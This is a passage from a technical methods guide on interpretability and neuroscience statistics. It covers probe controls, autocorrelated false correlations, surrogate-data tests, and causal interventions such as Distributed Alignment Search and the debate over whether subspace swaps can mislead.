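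A variable may also be a by-product of simpler quantities. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to report the nesting depth at each point in a sequence of brackets. The depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any activity that contains those two counts. The sequences "([" and "[(" have the same depth, but their brackets must close in a different order. In a follow-up, Jiang used the identity of the open brackets as both the training target and the probe target, at positions where the count gives no clue.

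Rare values are another problem, because a probe can score well by getting the common values right. When Jiang counted brackets in Python code, only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 chunks, and some of those were very rare. Overall accuracy differed by up to 0.55 from balanced accuracy, which gives every value equal weight.

### Unrelated signals that drift slowly

*Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, in The Transmitter, describes a satirical 2021 study in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of the neurons recorded in mouse brains correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Standard significance tests can produce such results because they treat every moment as an independent sample, although firing rates and prices both change slowly.

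We can calculate how much difference this makes. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* gives an early correction for two unrelated series, in each of which the next value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus fresh noise:

N̂ = N × (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the lag-one correlations, which measure how closely each value in a series resembles the one before it, and N̂ is the effective number of independent samples. With 1,000 samples and lag-one correlations of 0.98, this comes to

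N̂ = 1,000 × (1 − 0.9604) / (1 + 0.9604) ≈ 20

The typical size of a chance correlation is about 1/√N̂, or 0.22, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 independent samples. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore 1.3 standard deviations from zero, but treating the samples as independent would put it at more than nine. For a random walk, where the lag-one correlation approaches 1, the effective sample size approaches zero, and a longer recording doesn't make chance correlations smaller.

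*Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level* (2016) compares global mean sea level with 10,000 simulated random walks that drift upwards. More than half of the walks had a correlation above 0.75 with sea level. The correlations between year-to-year changes were zero on average and 0.37 at most.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* describes the same problem in research on action values, the reward an animal expects from each action. These values change slowly as the animal learns. Simulated neurons whose activity was only a random walk often passed the standard test for encoding action values, and more passed when the walk drifted faster.

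Testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem if the data all come from one run. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials, together with a behavioural variable that had nothing to do with them. He then tried to predict the variable from the neurons. These are the percentages of simulations in which the neurons seemed to help on held-out trials:

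| Held-out trials | Variable that switches between two values | Variable that changes continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Only trials after the training trials | 1% | 61% |

Harris also tried to remove the slow changes before testing, by predicting each value from the one before and keeping only the errors. This still gave too many false positives, because the simulated neurons changed in ways that this simple model didn't capture. Comparing yearly changes worked for the sea level, but it isn't safe in general.

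He defines a correlation between two series as a relationship that holds over repeats of the experiment, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of runs than to the number of time points. Language model researchers can easily meet this standard. A thousand short texts on unrelated subjects are much better evidence than one text a thousand times as long.

### What a probe can learn by itself

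A flexible probe may succeed by memorising answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

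| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random tags. Dropout, the usual way to keep such probes simple, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

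Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise.

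A control task has to allow the same shortcut as the real task. For parts of speech, the shortcut is the word's identity, but for many task variables it is position. The chain-of-thought study therefore included another control that assigned labels by position. Its control probes also had the same architecture and the same penalty on large weights as the real probes, because a comparison with a weaker probe would be weak evidence.

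High selectivity rules out memorisation as the explanation for a probe's high score, but it doesn't rule out correlated variables. For example, a probe that estimates the character count from a token's place in the line would be highly selective against random labels, because it doesn't memorise anything. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that high selectivity indicates that the activity genuinely encodes the property.

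Another common baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. If a probe does equally well on it, the score on the trained network isn't due to anything that network learned. This can easily happen with a character count, because untrained transformers encode position and roughly average the vectors of the tokens so far. A linear probe could learn the lengths of common tokens from their random vectors and so estimate the average token length. The count is the average length times the number of tokens, and a weighted sum of the two approximates that product fairly well over a short line.

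A lower score on the untrained network is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task with random labels also drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. Random labels have nothing to do with training, so the untrained model's activity must be harder to decode in general. It therefore makes sense to run both tasks on both networks. If training raises the score on the real task by 20 points and the score on random labels by 18, the network has probably learned little about the variable. If the untrained network does just as well, the trained one may still have learned to use a signal that its architecture already provides, but only an intervention can establish this.

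### Choosing where to look

Researchers usually examine many layers, components and plots before they choose one to report. Suppose the activity is unrelated to the task variable, and chance correlations are typically about 0.22, as calculated above. With 32 independent layers, the highest correlation would average about 0.46. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a significance test that treats the best layer as the only one examined will still overstate the result's significance.

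In 2009, brain-imaging researchers argued publicly about this mistake, which they call double dipping or circular analysis. Neuroskeptic (2012), in *Voodoo Neuroscience Revisited*, recalls the draft paper that found it in half of the published work in one field. According to Jarrett (2009), in *It's those Voodoo correlations again*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte thought the mistake had distorted the affected studies' data to varying degrees, but didn't consider all of the studies invalid.

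The distortion can be very large in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a researcher randomly splits 100 vectors of pure noise into two groups of 50, and each vector has 4,096 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, the averages of the two groups will be about √(4,096 × 2/50), or 12.8, apart. Along the line that joins these averages, the vectors form two separate clusters, each with a standard deviation of about 1. If the researcher splits new noise vectors the same way and plots them along that line, there is almost no gap between the groups.

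It is safest to choose the layer, the components and the axes of the plot on one set of runs and test the claim on another. *From Signals to Trajectories* (Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to analysing paths of brain activity, recommends that researchers doing decoding studies fit PCA only to the training data, even though PCA uses no labels. It also warns that visual separation between two conditions isn't enough to establish a meaningful effect.

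Jiang points out that when a probe scores perfectly at several layers, the software's tie-breaking rule determines which layer counts as best, and so affects every later measurement at that layer.

### Averages of runs that jump

The spread between runs can show whether a gradually rising average comes from sudden jumps in individual runs. In the earlier example, ten runs each jump from 0 to 1 at a different token. When half of them have jumped, the average is 0.5, and the standard deviation across runs is also 0.5. If all ten had risen gradually together, they would be near 0.5 at that point and differ only by noise.

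Averaging over jumps can also produce a curve that bends. Suppose activity in each run jumps from point A to point B and later to point C, at times that vary from run to run. The average across runs at any moment is a weighted mean of the three points, so it follows a smooth arc inside the triangle ABC, even though each run is only ever at A, B or C.

Averages over separate inputs have the same weakness. Suppose a network represents only whether a line is nearly full, and the length at which it switches varies evenly between 20 and 80 characters from text to text. Over that range, the average activity for each character count moves steadily along a straight line from the activity of one state to that of the other. The averages are in the correct order even though the network has only two states. Averages over m states span at most m − 1 dimensions, so a curve that spans six, as the one for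 character counts roughly does, needs at least seven states. A plot of the individual vectors would show whether they lie near the curve or only at a few points.

Movement should be measured before averaging. Hadid and colleagues, for example, calculate the speed of activity in each trial and then average the speeds. In the ten-run example, every run moves a full unit within one token, while the averaged path never moves more than 0.1 units per token.

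### Plots made from neighbours

Plots made with t-SNE and UMAP can distort distances so much that only the closest neighbours in them mean anything. t-SNE starts by turning the distance d(i, j) between two activation vectors into a probability that i would pick j as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

It sets the width σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on a page so that probabilities calculated from their distances there match the original ones as closely as possible.

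If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, its widths are ten times as large and its probabilities are the same, so the method draws both clusters at about the same size. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. A point ten widths away has a weight of exp(−50) and a point a hundred widths away has a weight of exp(−5,000). Both are practically zero, so the difference has almost no effect on how far away the method places each point. UMAP uses a different formula but also rescales distances around each point.

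A low-dimensional plot of a representation manifold can break a continuous curve into islands where the data are sparse, and equal steps along a plotted curve needn't be equal in the network. Neighbouring tokens in a text have similar vectors, so a plot of several texts may show each text as a thread, whatever variable the researcher uses to colour it. Taking one token from each text removes the threads. Any claim about distance or order should rest on measurements in the original space, and a shape that disappears when the plot is redone with a different number of neighbours or a different random start isn't worth explaining.

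### Surrogate data

Surrogate data are artificial data that keep chosen simple properties of the real data and lack the structure being tested. A researcher typically makes several hundred sets of them, repeats the entire analysis on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the real data:

p = (1 + number of surrogates that score at least as high) / (1 + number of surrogates)

If 9 of 999 surrogates reach the real score, p is 0.01. The analysis of each surrogate should repeat the researcher's choices too, so if the researcher reported the best of 32 layers, each surrogate's score should also come from its own best layer.

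Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, show why raw scores need such a comparison. They recorded brain waves from 121 people listening to a story, reconstructed features of the speech from the recordings, and correlated each reconstruction with the real feature. One of the highest correlations was for the speech's loudness, filtered to keep only frequencies between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second. This signal carries almost no information about the speech, but it is so close to a pure wave that a high correlation mainly requires matching its timing.

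There are four common ways to make surrogates from a series:

| Method | What it keeps | What it destroys | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the time points | The set of values | Their order, and so all smoothness | Chance correlations come out too small |
| Shift the series in a circle, moving the end to the start | The order of the values, except at the join | The alignment with the other series | Small shifts leave the series nearly aligned, and the join creates a jump |
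| Split the series into waves, shift each by a random amount and add them up again | The strength of each frequency | Sudden onsets and other events that need the waves to line up | The two ends of the series have to meet |
| Swap labels between runs | Every series as it was, with any trend that all runs share | The link between a run's activity and its own labels | It needs several comparable runs |

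In the brain-wave data, shuffling gave by far the narrowest range of chance correlations. Shuffling turns a smooth signal into a jagged one, which is unlikely to match a smooth reconstruction, so almost any real correlation looks significant. Circular shifts gave chance correlations that averaged above zero. The loudness of speech stays correlated with itself for about 2.5 seconds, and the researchers estimate that 100 sufficiently different shifts would take at least 4.25 minutes of recording.

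Geirnaert and colleagues chose to compare each reconstruction with real speech from a different part of the story, which is close to swapping labels. They don't consider any method best for every purpose, since each tests a different null hypothesis. In Harris's simulations, two of these methods, circular shifts and random phases, produced many false positives. Circular shifts created a jump where the ends were joined, and random phases forced the ends to meet, so the surrogates were worse predictors than real unrelated series. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) states the exact condition for using circular shifts, which is that if the two series are unrelated, circularly shifting one must leave the probabilities of all outcomes unchanged. Text will seldom meet this condition, since documents tend to start and end differently.

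*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) avoids the join by sliding one series past a segment of the other and discarding whatever no longer overlaps. The test requires one series to be stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time. In Harris's simulations, a cautious version with 19 shifts in each direction gave false positives in less than 3% of cases. It detected a real relationship every time for the binary variable and 89% of the time for the continuous one.

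Swapping labels between runs is often the most practical method for language models, because runs are plentiful. Harris advises using at least five, which can be arranged in 120 ways. The researcher can align many texts by token position and give each text the full sequence of character counts from another. The swapped counts are as smooth as the real ones and have the same relation to position. Shuffling labels separately at each position would preserve the relation to position but not the smoothness.

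If the experimenter generated the variable at random, an even better test is to draw new histories of the variable by the same random rule and check whether the recorded activity predicts the real history better than the new ones. Harris calls these new histories pseudosessions, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses them for the side of the screen on which each stimulus appeared. Similarly, a researcher could insert line breaks into a text at random, draw 999 other sets of breaks by the same rule, and work out the character counts that each set would have produced. If the network ignores line breaks, the real counts should be no easier to predict from its activity than the others. The test wouldn't show whether the network counts characters or tokens, however, because both counts restart at the real breaks.

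### Elsayed and Cunningham's maximum-entropy method

These surrogates test whether activity is related to a variable. The dispute over rotation in the motor cortex was instead about whether smooth signals and correlated neurons could by themselves explain a pattern within the activity. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a test for such questions in *Structure in neural population recordings*.

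The data form a block with one entry Z(t, k, c) for each time t, neuron k and condition c, where a condition might be a reach in a particular direction. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* sets out the method, which has four steps:

1. Subtract averages so that what remains, Z̄, averages zero at each time, for each neuron and in each condition.
2. Summarise Z̄ in three tables of covariances. The entry for times i and j in the time table is the sum of Z̄(i, k, c) × Z̄(j, k, c) over all neurons and conditions. It is large if the activity at the two times is similar, so this table records how smooth the activity is. The neuron table records which neurons vary together, and the condition table records which conditions produce similar activity.
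3. Consider all probability distributions P whose expected averages and tables match the real ones, and choose the one with the greatest entropy, −∫ P log P. This distribution adds as little further structure as possible.
4. Draw surrogates from it and run the same analysis on them as on the real data.

The distribution in step 3 turns out to be Gaussian. The eigenvectors of the three tables are patterns over time, over neurons and over conditions. Any dataset is a sum of products of one pattern of each kind, each product with its own coefficient. In the surrogates, the coefficients are independent random numbers with an average of zero and variance

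v(i, j, l) = 1 / (αᵢ + βⱼ + γₗ)

for time pattern i, neuron pattern j and condition pattern l. The method chooses the numbers α, β and γ so that the variances add up to the eigenvalues of the tables. Each surrogate therefore contains about the right amount of every pattern but combines them at random.

Suppose two neurons trace a circle anticlockwise in each of eight conditions, from eight evenly spaced starting points. Each neuron's activity over time is then a mixture of a cosine and a sine. If the surrogates keep only the time and neuron tables, each neuron follows a random mixture of these two waves in each condition, so the activity still traces an ellipse every time. A loop alone is therefore evidence only of smooth, correlated signals. However, the direction of each loop is random, and all eight turn the same way in only 1 of 128 surrogates. Keeping the condition table as well makes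 the test much stricter, because conditions with nearby starting points must then have similar activity. All eight loops then turn the same way in more than a fifth of the surrogates.

Elsayed and Cunningham applied their test to motor cortex recordings and found that a single dynamical rule fitted the real activity better than it fitted surrogate data that matched it on all three tables. Smoothness and correlations between neurons or between conditions therefore don't fully explain the rotations. This result addresses part of the criticism of the original study, but it doesn't rule out that something outside the recorded population drives the activity.

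*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) shows both limits of the test. The researchers' own recordings also passed when compared with 1,000 surrogates, but the result was no longer significant when they reduced the number of neurons to match the smaller number of muscle and movement signals. A failed test may therefore mean only that there were too few signals. The researchers also trained networks to control a model arm, and the activity still rotated in networks without recurrent connections, so rotation doesn't require neurons in the population to drive one another.

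The surrogates also lack some ordinary properties of real data. Firing rates can't be negative, and a few coordinates of a language model's residual stream often have extremely large values. A Gaussian surrogate has neither property, so a structure that depends on one of them could pass the test without being interesting.

The test is useless for many representation manifolds, because the covariances it preserves already determine the shape. For example, the first two principal components of the circle of months depend only on how similar the average vectors for different months are. With months as the conditions, the condition table contains exactly these similarities, so the surrogates would show much the same circle as the real data, whether or not the network uses it.

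## Interventions that test whether the structure is used

Activity could pass every statistical test described so far even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether a network uses a structure, researchers change the activity partway through a run, keep the input fixed, and see how this affects the output.

### Deleting, shifting and swapping

Most of these interventions change only the part of an activation vector that lies in a chosen subspace. If the columns of U form an orthonormal basis for that subspace, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects a vector a onto it. The part of a inside the subspace is Pa, and the remainder is a − Pa.

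| Intervention | New activation vector |
|---|---|
| Delete the subspace | a − Pa |
| Replace the mean for value z with the mean for z′ | a + P(μ(z′) − μ(z)) |
| Interchange: copy the subspace from another run | a + P(s − a) |

Here μ(z) is the average activation vector for the value z. In an interchange, a comes from the base run, which the researcher alters, and s comes from the source run.

Suppose the subspace is the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and the base vector is (2, 1). Its component along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so Pa is 2u, or (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6).

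- Deletion leaves only the remainder, (0.8, −0.6).
- If the average reading is 2.5 for the base run's value and 4.5 for the new value, replacing the mean adds 2u. The result is (3.2, 2.6), with a reading of 4.
- If the source vector is (2.2, 4.6), its reading is 5, so the interchange adds 3u and gives (3.8, 3.4). The reading is now 5, but the remainder is still the base run's.

If deleting a subspace makes a model break lines in the wrong places, the model needed something in that subspace, but the damage isn't enough to identify what. Deletion sets the subspace's reading to zero, which may be a value that never normally occurs, so it is safer to set the reading to its average over many runs. A lack of damage doesn't prove that the subspace is unused, because the network may hold the same variable somewhere else or have backup components that become active when the usual ones fail (Makelov,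 Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

Replacing the mean is more informative because the researcher can predict which way the output should move. But the difference between the averages for two line lengths also reflects word count and anything else that changes with length. An interchange doesn't use averages, and it lets the researcher make a definite prediction for each pair of runs. It still copies everything in the subspace, so the researcher should pair runs that differ in the variable but match on its likely confounds.

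An interchange can also create a vector that no real run would produce. If real runs only produce vectors on a circle of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a vector outside any region except a box with its sides parallel to the axes. In language models, they found that mean replacement, reconstruction with an SAE and learned subspace swaps all moved activity away from its natural distribution.

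Displacing an activation a by v may be harmless. If the next weights W satisfy Wv = 0, then W(a + v) = Wa and nothing changes downstream. But a displacement can also switch on a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. The output may then change exactly as predicted, even though the network doesn't normally use that pathway.

### Four controls

A common control is to repeat the intervention on random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Suppose the base and source vectors are 40 apart in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and swapping along the chosen direction moves the activity by 5. Swapping along a random direction typically moves it by 40/√4,096, or about 0.6. This change is so much smaller that it would probably have less effect even if the chosen direction had no special role.

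If an intervention moves the activity by 5, a control with a matched change in norm also moves it by 5, but in a random direction. Even this control is fairly easy to beat, because the network may ignore most random directions. Swapping a subspace that encodes a different variable is a harder comparison, provided the swap moves the activity equally far.

A third control is to check outputs that the intervention should not affect. An intervention on line length should change where the model breaks the line but barely affect its choice of words. If the model also starts to misspell names, the intervention has changed more than the length.

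Finally, the researcher should test values that were not used to choose the subspace. For example, one could leave out every fifth line length when choosing it, then swap in activity from lines of those lengths. A subspace that works only for the lengths used to find it may be just a list of special cases.

### Distributed Alignment Search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that learns which subspace to swap. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) works as follows:

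1. Write down a causal model of the task, which is a small program with named intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer and assign a number of dimensions to each variable.
3. Take a base input and a source input. In the causal model, give one variable the value it has for the source input, keep everything else from the base input, and record the answer.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network. Rotate both activation vectors with a matrix R, copy the coordinates assigned to that variable from source to base, and rotate back.
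5. Adjust R by gradient descent until the network's answers after the swaps match the causal model's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. On new pairs of inputs, count how often the answers match. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The formula for the swap is

a′ = Rᵀ(DRs + (I − D)Ra)

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each copied coordinate and a 0 elsewhere. It is the same interchange as before, with P = RᵀDR.

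Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs (p, q) rotated by 20°:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, copying p from the source should turn the base into (1, 1), so the causal model's answer is "true". If we copy the first neuron instead, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false". A researcher who swapped only neurons would conclude that the network has no separate variable for p. Rotating the hidden vectors by −20° recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when rotated back. The sum is 1.88, so the network answers "true".

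The main DAS experiment used a three-layer network that received four objects and reported whether (w = x) = (y = z). The causal model first computes the two equalities and then compares them. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy at the first layer, while the best groups of neurons found by a search reached 60%. An alternative causal model that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. These figures are the best of three attempts and come from the pairs used to learn the rotation, so the comparison between causal models is more informative than the perfect score.

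A perfect score can also be misleading about which variable the network has computed. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to BERT, an early language model from Google, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. At layer 9, they found a subspace for "the first word implies the second", and copying its value from one input to another produced the predicted output every time. But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. The model had stored the two words, such as "dog" and "animal", separately, and copying both also copies the relation between them. The subspace for w = x in the equality network did not split this way.

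### What DAS assumes instead of neurons

DAS doesn't require any neuron to have a meaning, and rotating a layer's axes wouldn't change the best possible score, because R could compensate for the rotation. It does assume that each variable has its own linear subspace, at right angles to the others. Bushnaq's imaginary model, where animals and attributes share fifty dimensions, violates this assumption.

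The researcher also has to supply the causal model, the layer and the number of dimensions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over the number of dimensions. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the boundaries between the subspaces along with the rotation.

Freely choosing the subspace doesn't guarantee success. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in written addition, in two versions of a language model. The learned subspaces took up about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. On new problems, swapping the values in these subspaces produced the correct altered answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

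### Number variables in small networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used DAS to find out how networks keep count. Each sequence had between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network then had to produce one response token for each demonstration token and stop. No token in the training data represented a number. The researchers trained recurrent networks (GRUs and LSTMs) and small transformers, and analysed networks that were right more than 99% of the time.

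The study compared two main causal models for the recurrent networks. In the Up-Down model, a single count rises during the demonstration and falls during the response, and a second variable, the phase, records which of the two is under way. The Up-Up model keeps a separate rising count for each phase and stops when the two counts are equal. After a swap, a trial was correct only if the network produced every remaining response token and stopped at the right point.

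When the demonstration and response tokens were different, the recurrent networks matched the Up-Down model better. Consistent with this, a plot of one GRU's activity shows it moving along a line during the demonstration, jumping sideways at the trigger, and coming back along a parallel line during the response.

Individual neurons were a poor guide to the count. In an LSTM with 20 hidden units, two neurons correlated strongly with it, but swapping both of them gave the right behaviour only 39.9% of the time. Swapping one learned direction gave 82.6%. (This direction came from a more flexible version of DAS, described below.)

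Swaps also failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Grant and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the count is a graded quantity, unlike an exact integer in a computer program. That may be right, but the errors could also partly reflect less training on large counts, since small counts were more common in the data used to train both the networks and the rotations.

### When the alignment failed

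The alignment failed when the task was changed slightly to use the same token for both the demonstration and the response. GRUs still solved the task, but DAS scores were low for both causal models. In a plot of one such GRU, the activity moved along a line during the demonstration, then jumped back to the start of a parallel line. During the response, it moved in the same direction at a speed that depended on the number the GRU had to reproduce. Grant and colleagues wrote a new causal model of this pattern, but it scored only 58.1%.

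They then replaced the rotation with a wider class of maps, z = X(h + b), where h is the activation vector, X is an invertible symmetric matrix and b is a constant vector. The subspaces no longer have to be at right angles.

For example, suppose a network represents its state as count × (1, 0) + phase × (0.6, 0.8), where the phase is −1 during the demonstration and +1 during the response. The first coordinate equals the count plus 0.6 times the phase, so copying it between runs in different phases makes the count wrong by 1.2. Swapping along the direction perpendicular to the phase direction transfers the count correctly but disturbs the phase. No rotation solves both problems, but a linear map can isolate the count, which equals the first coordinate minus 0.75 times the second.

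With the wider class of maps, the count and phase of the Up-Down model scored above 95% in the GRUs that had failed before, but so did the two counts of the Up-Up model. Since the Up-Down count during the response is the difference between the two Up-Up counts, a map that can mix variables can convert one description into the other. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that researchers can recover and control count and phase through a linear map, not that these GRUs have separate variables for them. The extra flexibility did not make every causal model fit. Another model had accuracies of 72.2% in GRUs trained with different tokens and 89.4% in those trained with the same token.

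The two-layer transformers, by contrast, recalculated the answer at every token from the sequence so far. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire first-layer vector at the latest token with one from another sequence. If that vector had held a running count, the output should have followed the new count, but in 96.4% of cases the transformers continued as if the vector had not been replaced. A running count would have needed another attention layer for each step, because a token's vector can affect later tokens only from the next layer upwards.

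One causal model gives each demonstration token a value of +1 and each response token −1, then adds up all the values at every step. It scored 80.0% in these transformers. The score rose to 93.5% in transformers trained with filler tokens, which broke the link between the count and the position in the sequence, so the original transformers had probably relied partly on position.

### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

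Makelov and colleagues object that a learned subspace can change a network's behaviour even if the network doesn't normally use it. Their simplest example has one input x and three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

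Now suppose we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the first, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had copied the source input. But the third neuron, which normally carries the input to the output, hasn't changed. The swap used variation in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

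They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had traced how attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and found that the MLP at layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. They then measured how much a swap along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

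| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the heads reading the signal ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

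The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the input don't affect the output. That leaves many directions that could vary with the signal but have no effect by themselves. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a combination in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They still found one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

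In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activity varies in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction will normally lie partly along some of them. In the three-neuron example, they started with the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), and removed the part that later weights ignore, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping activity along the remaining direction gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejected the one direction that everyone agrees is right.

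That calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length, but the projection formula requires a length of 1. With that correction, the output is 5. The dormant direction also gives 5 when corrected, so the test can't separate the two in a network with only one output. The general point about ignored directions still holds, so researchers shouldn't reject a subspace just because part of it has no effect.

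Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 Small gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They point out that the preference measure can exaggerate a change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to a signal, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

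In another experiment, on recalled facts, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The remaining dispute is partly about units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three hidden neurons in their example makes the "illusory" direction look like the faithful one. Their case against the MLP direction depends on the assumption that an MLP is a meaningful part of the network, which someone who leaves the units open may not accept.

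Their advice is still useful without that assumption. Swapping the whole MLP had no effect in the expected direction, so if a partial swap does, it is producing a combination of activity that needs explaining. They recommend making the swap in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute to a token's vector passes through it and no signal can bypass the swap.

### Maps that do the computation themselves

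Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if R can be any invertible function instead of a rotation, DAS can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that different inputs never produce the same activation vector and that every layer has some vector for each possible output.

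The reason is roughly that a sufficiently flexible map can treat each activation vector as a label for its input, compute the algorithm's variables from that label, and give each variable its own coordinates. After a swap, the inverse of the map can output any vector that makes the network give the required answer. The match is perfect, but it comes from computation in the map rather than in the network.

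Sutter and colleagues learned such maps in practice with invertible neural networks. On the equality task, their map scored over 80% in a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using an algorithm with a variable for the order of the names. The flexible map scored 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, the score rose during training at about the same time as the model's own accuracy.

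These maps worked on new sentences, so the usual split between training and test data doesn't answer the objection. But the map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training data. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. Sutter and colleagues conclude that this kind of generalisation should play a crucial role, but they don't offer a general rule for deciding how complex a map may be.

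### What restriction makes a positive result informative

The map should be too simple to compute the variable for itself. A linear map fixed in advance is a reasonable starting point, and it doesn't rule out curves. If the months lie on a circle in a plane of their own, swapping that plane moves the activity from one month to another. (It doesn't reveal whether the network reads the whole circle or only one direction in the plane.)

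The subspace should also be small. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space involves k(d − k) free parameters. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,095 for a single direction but about 4.2 million for half the space. Geiger and colleagues saw the effect of a larger search space when they applied DAS to untrained networks. DAS did no better than chance in small networks, but its score rose as the hidden layer became far larger than the 16-number input.

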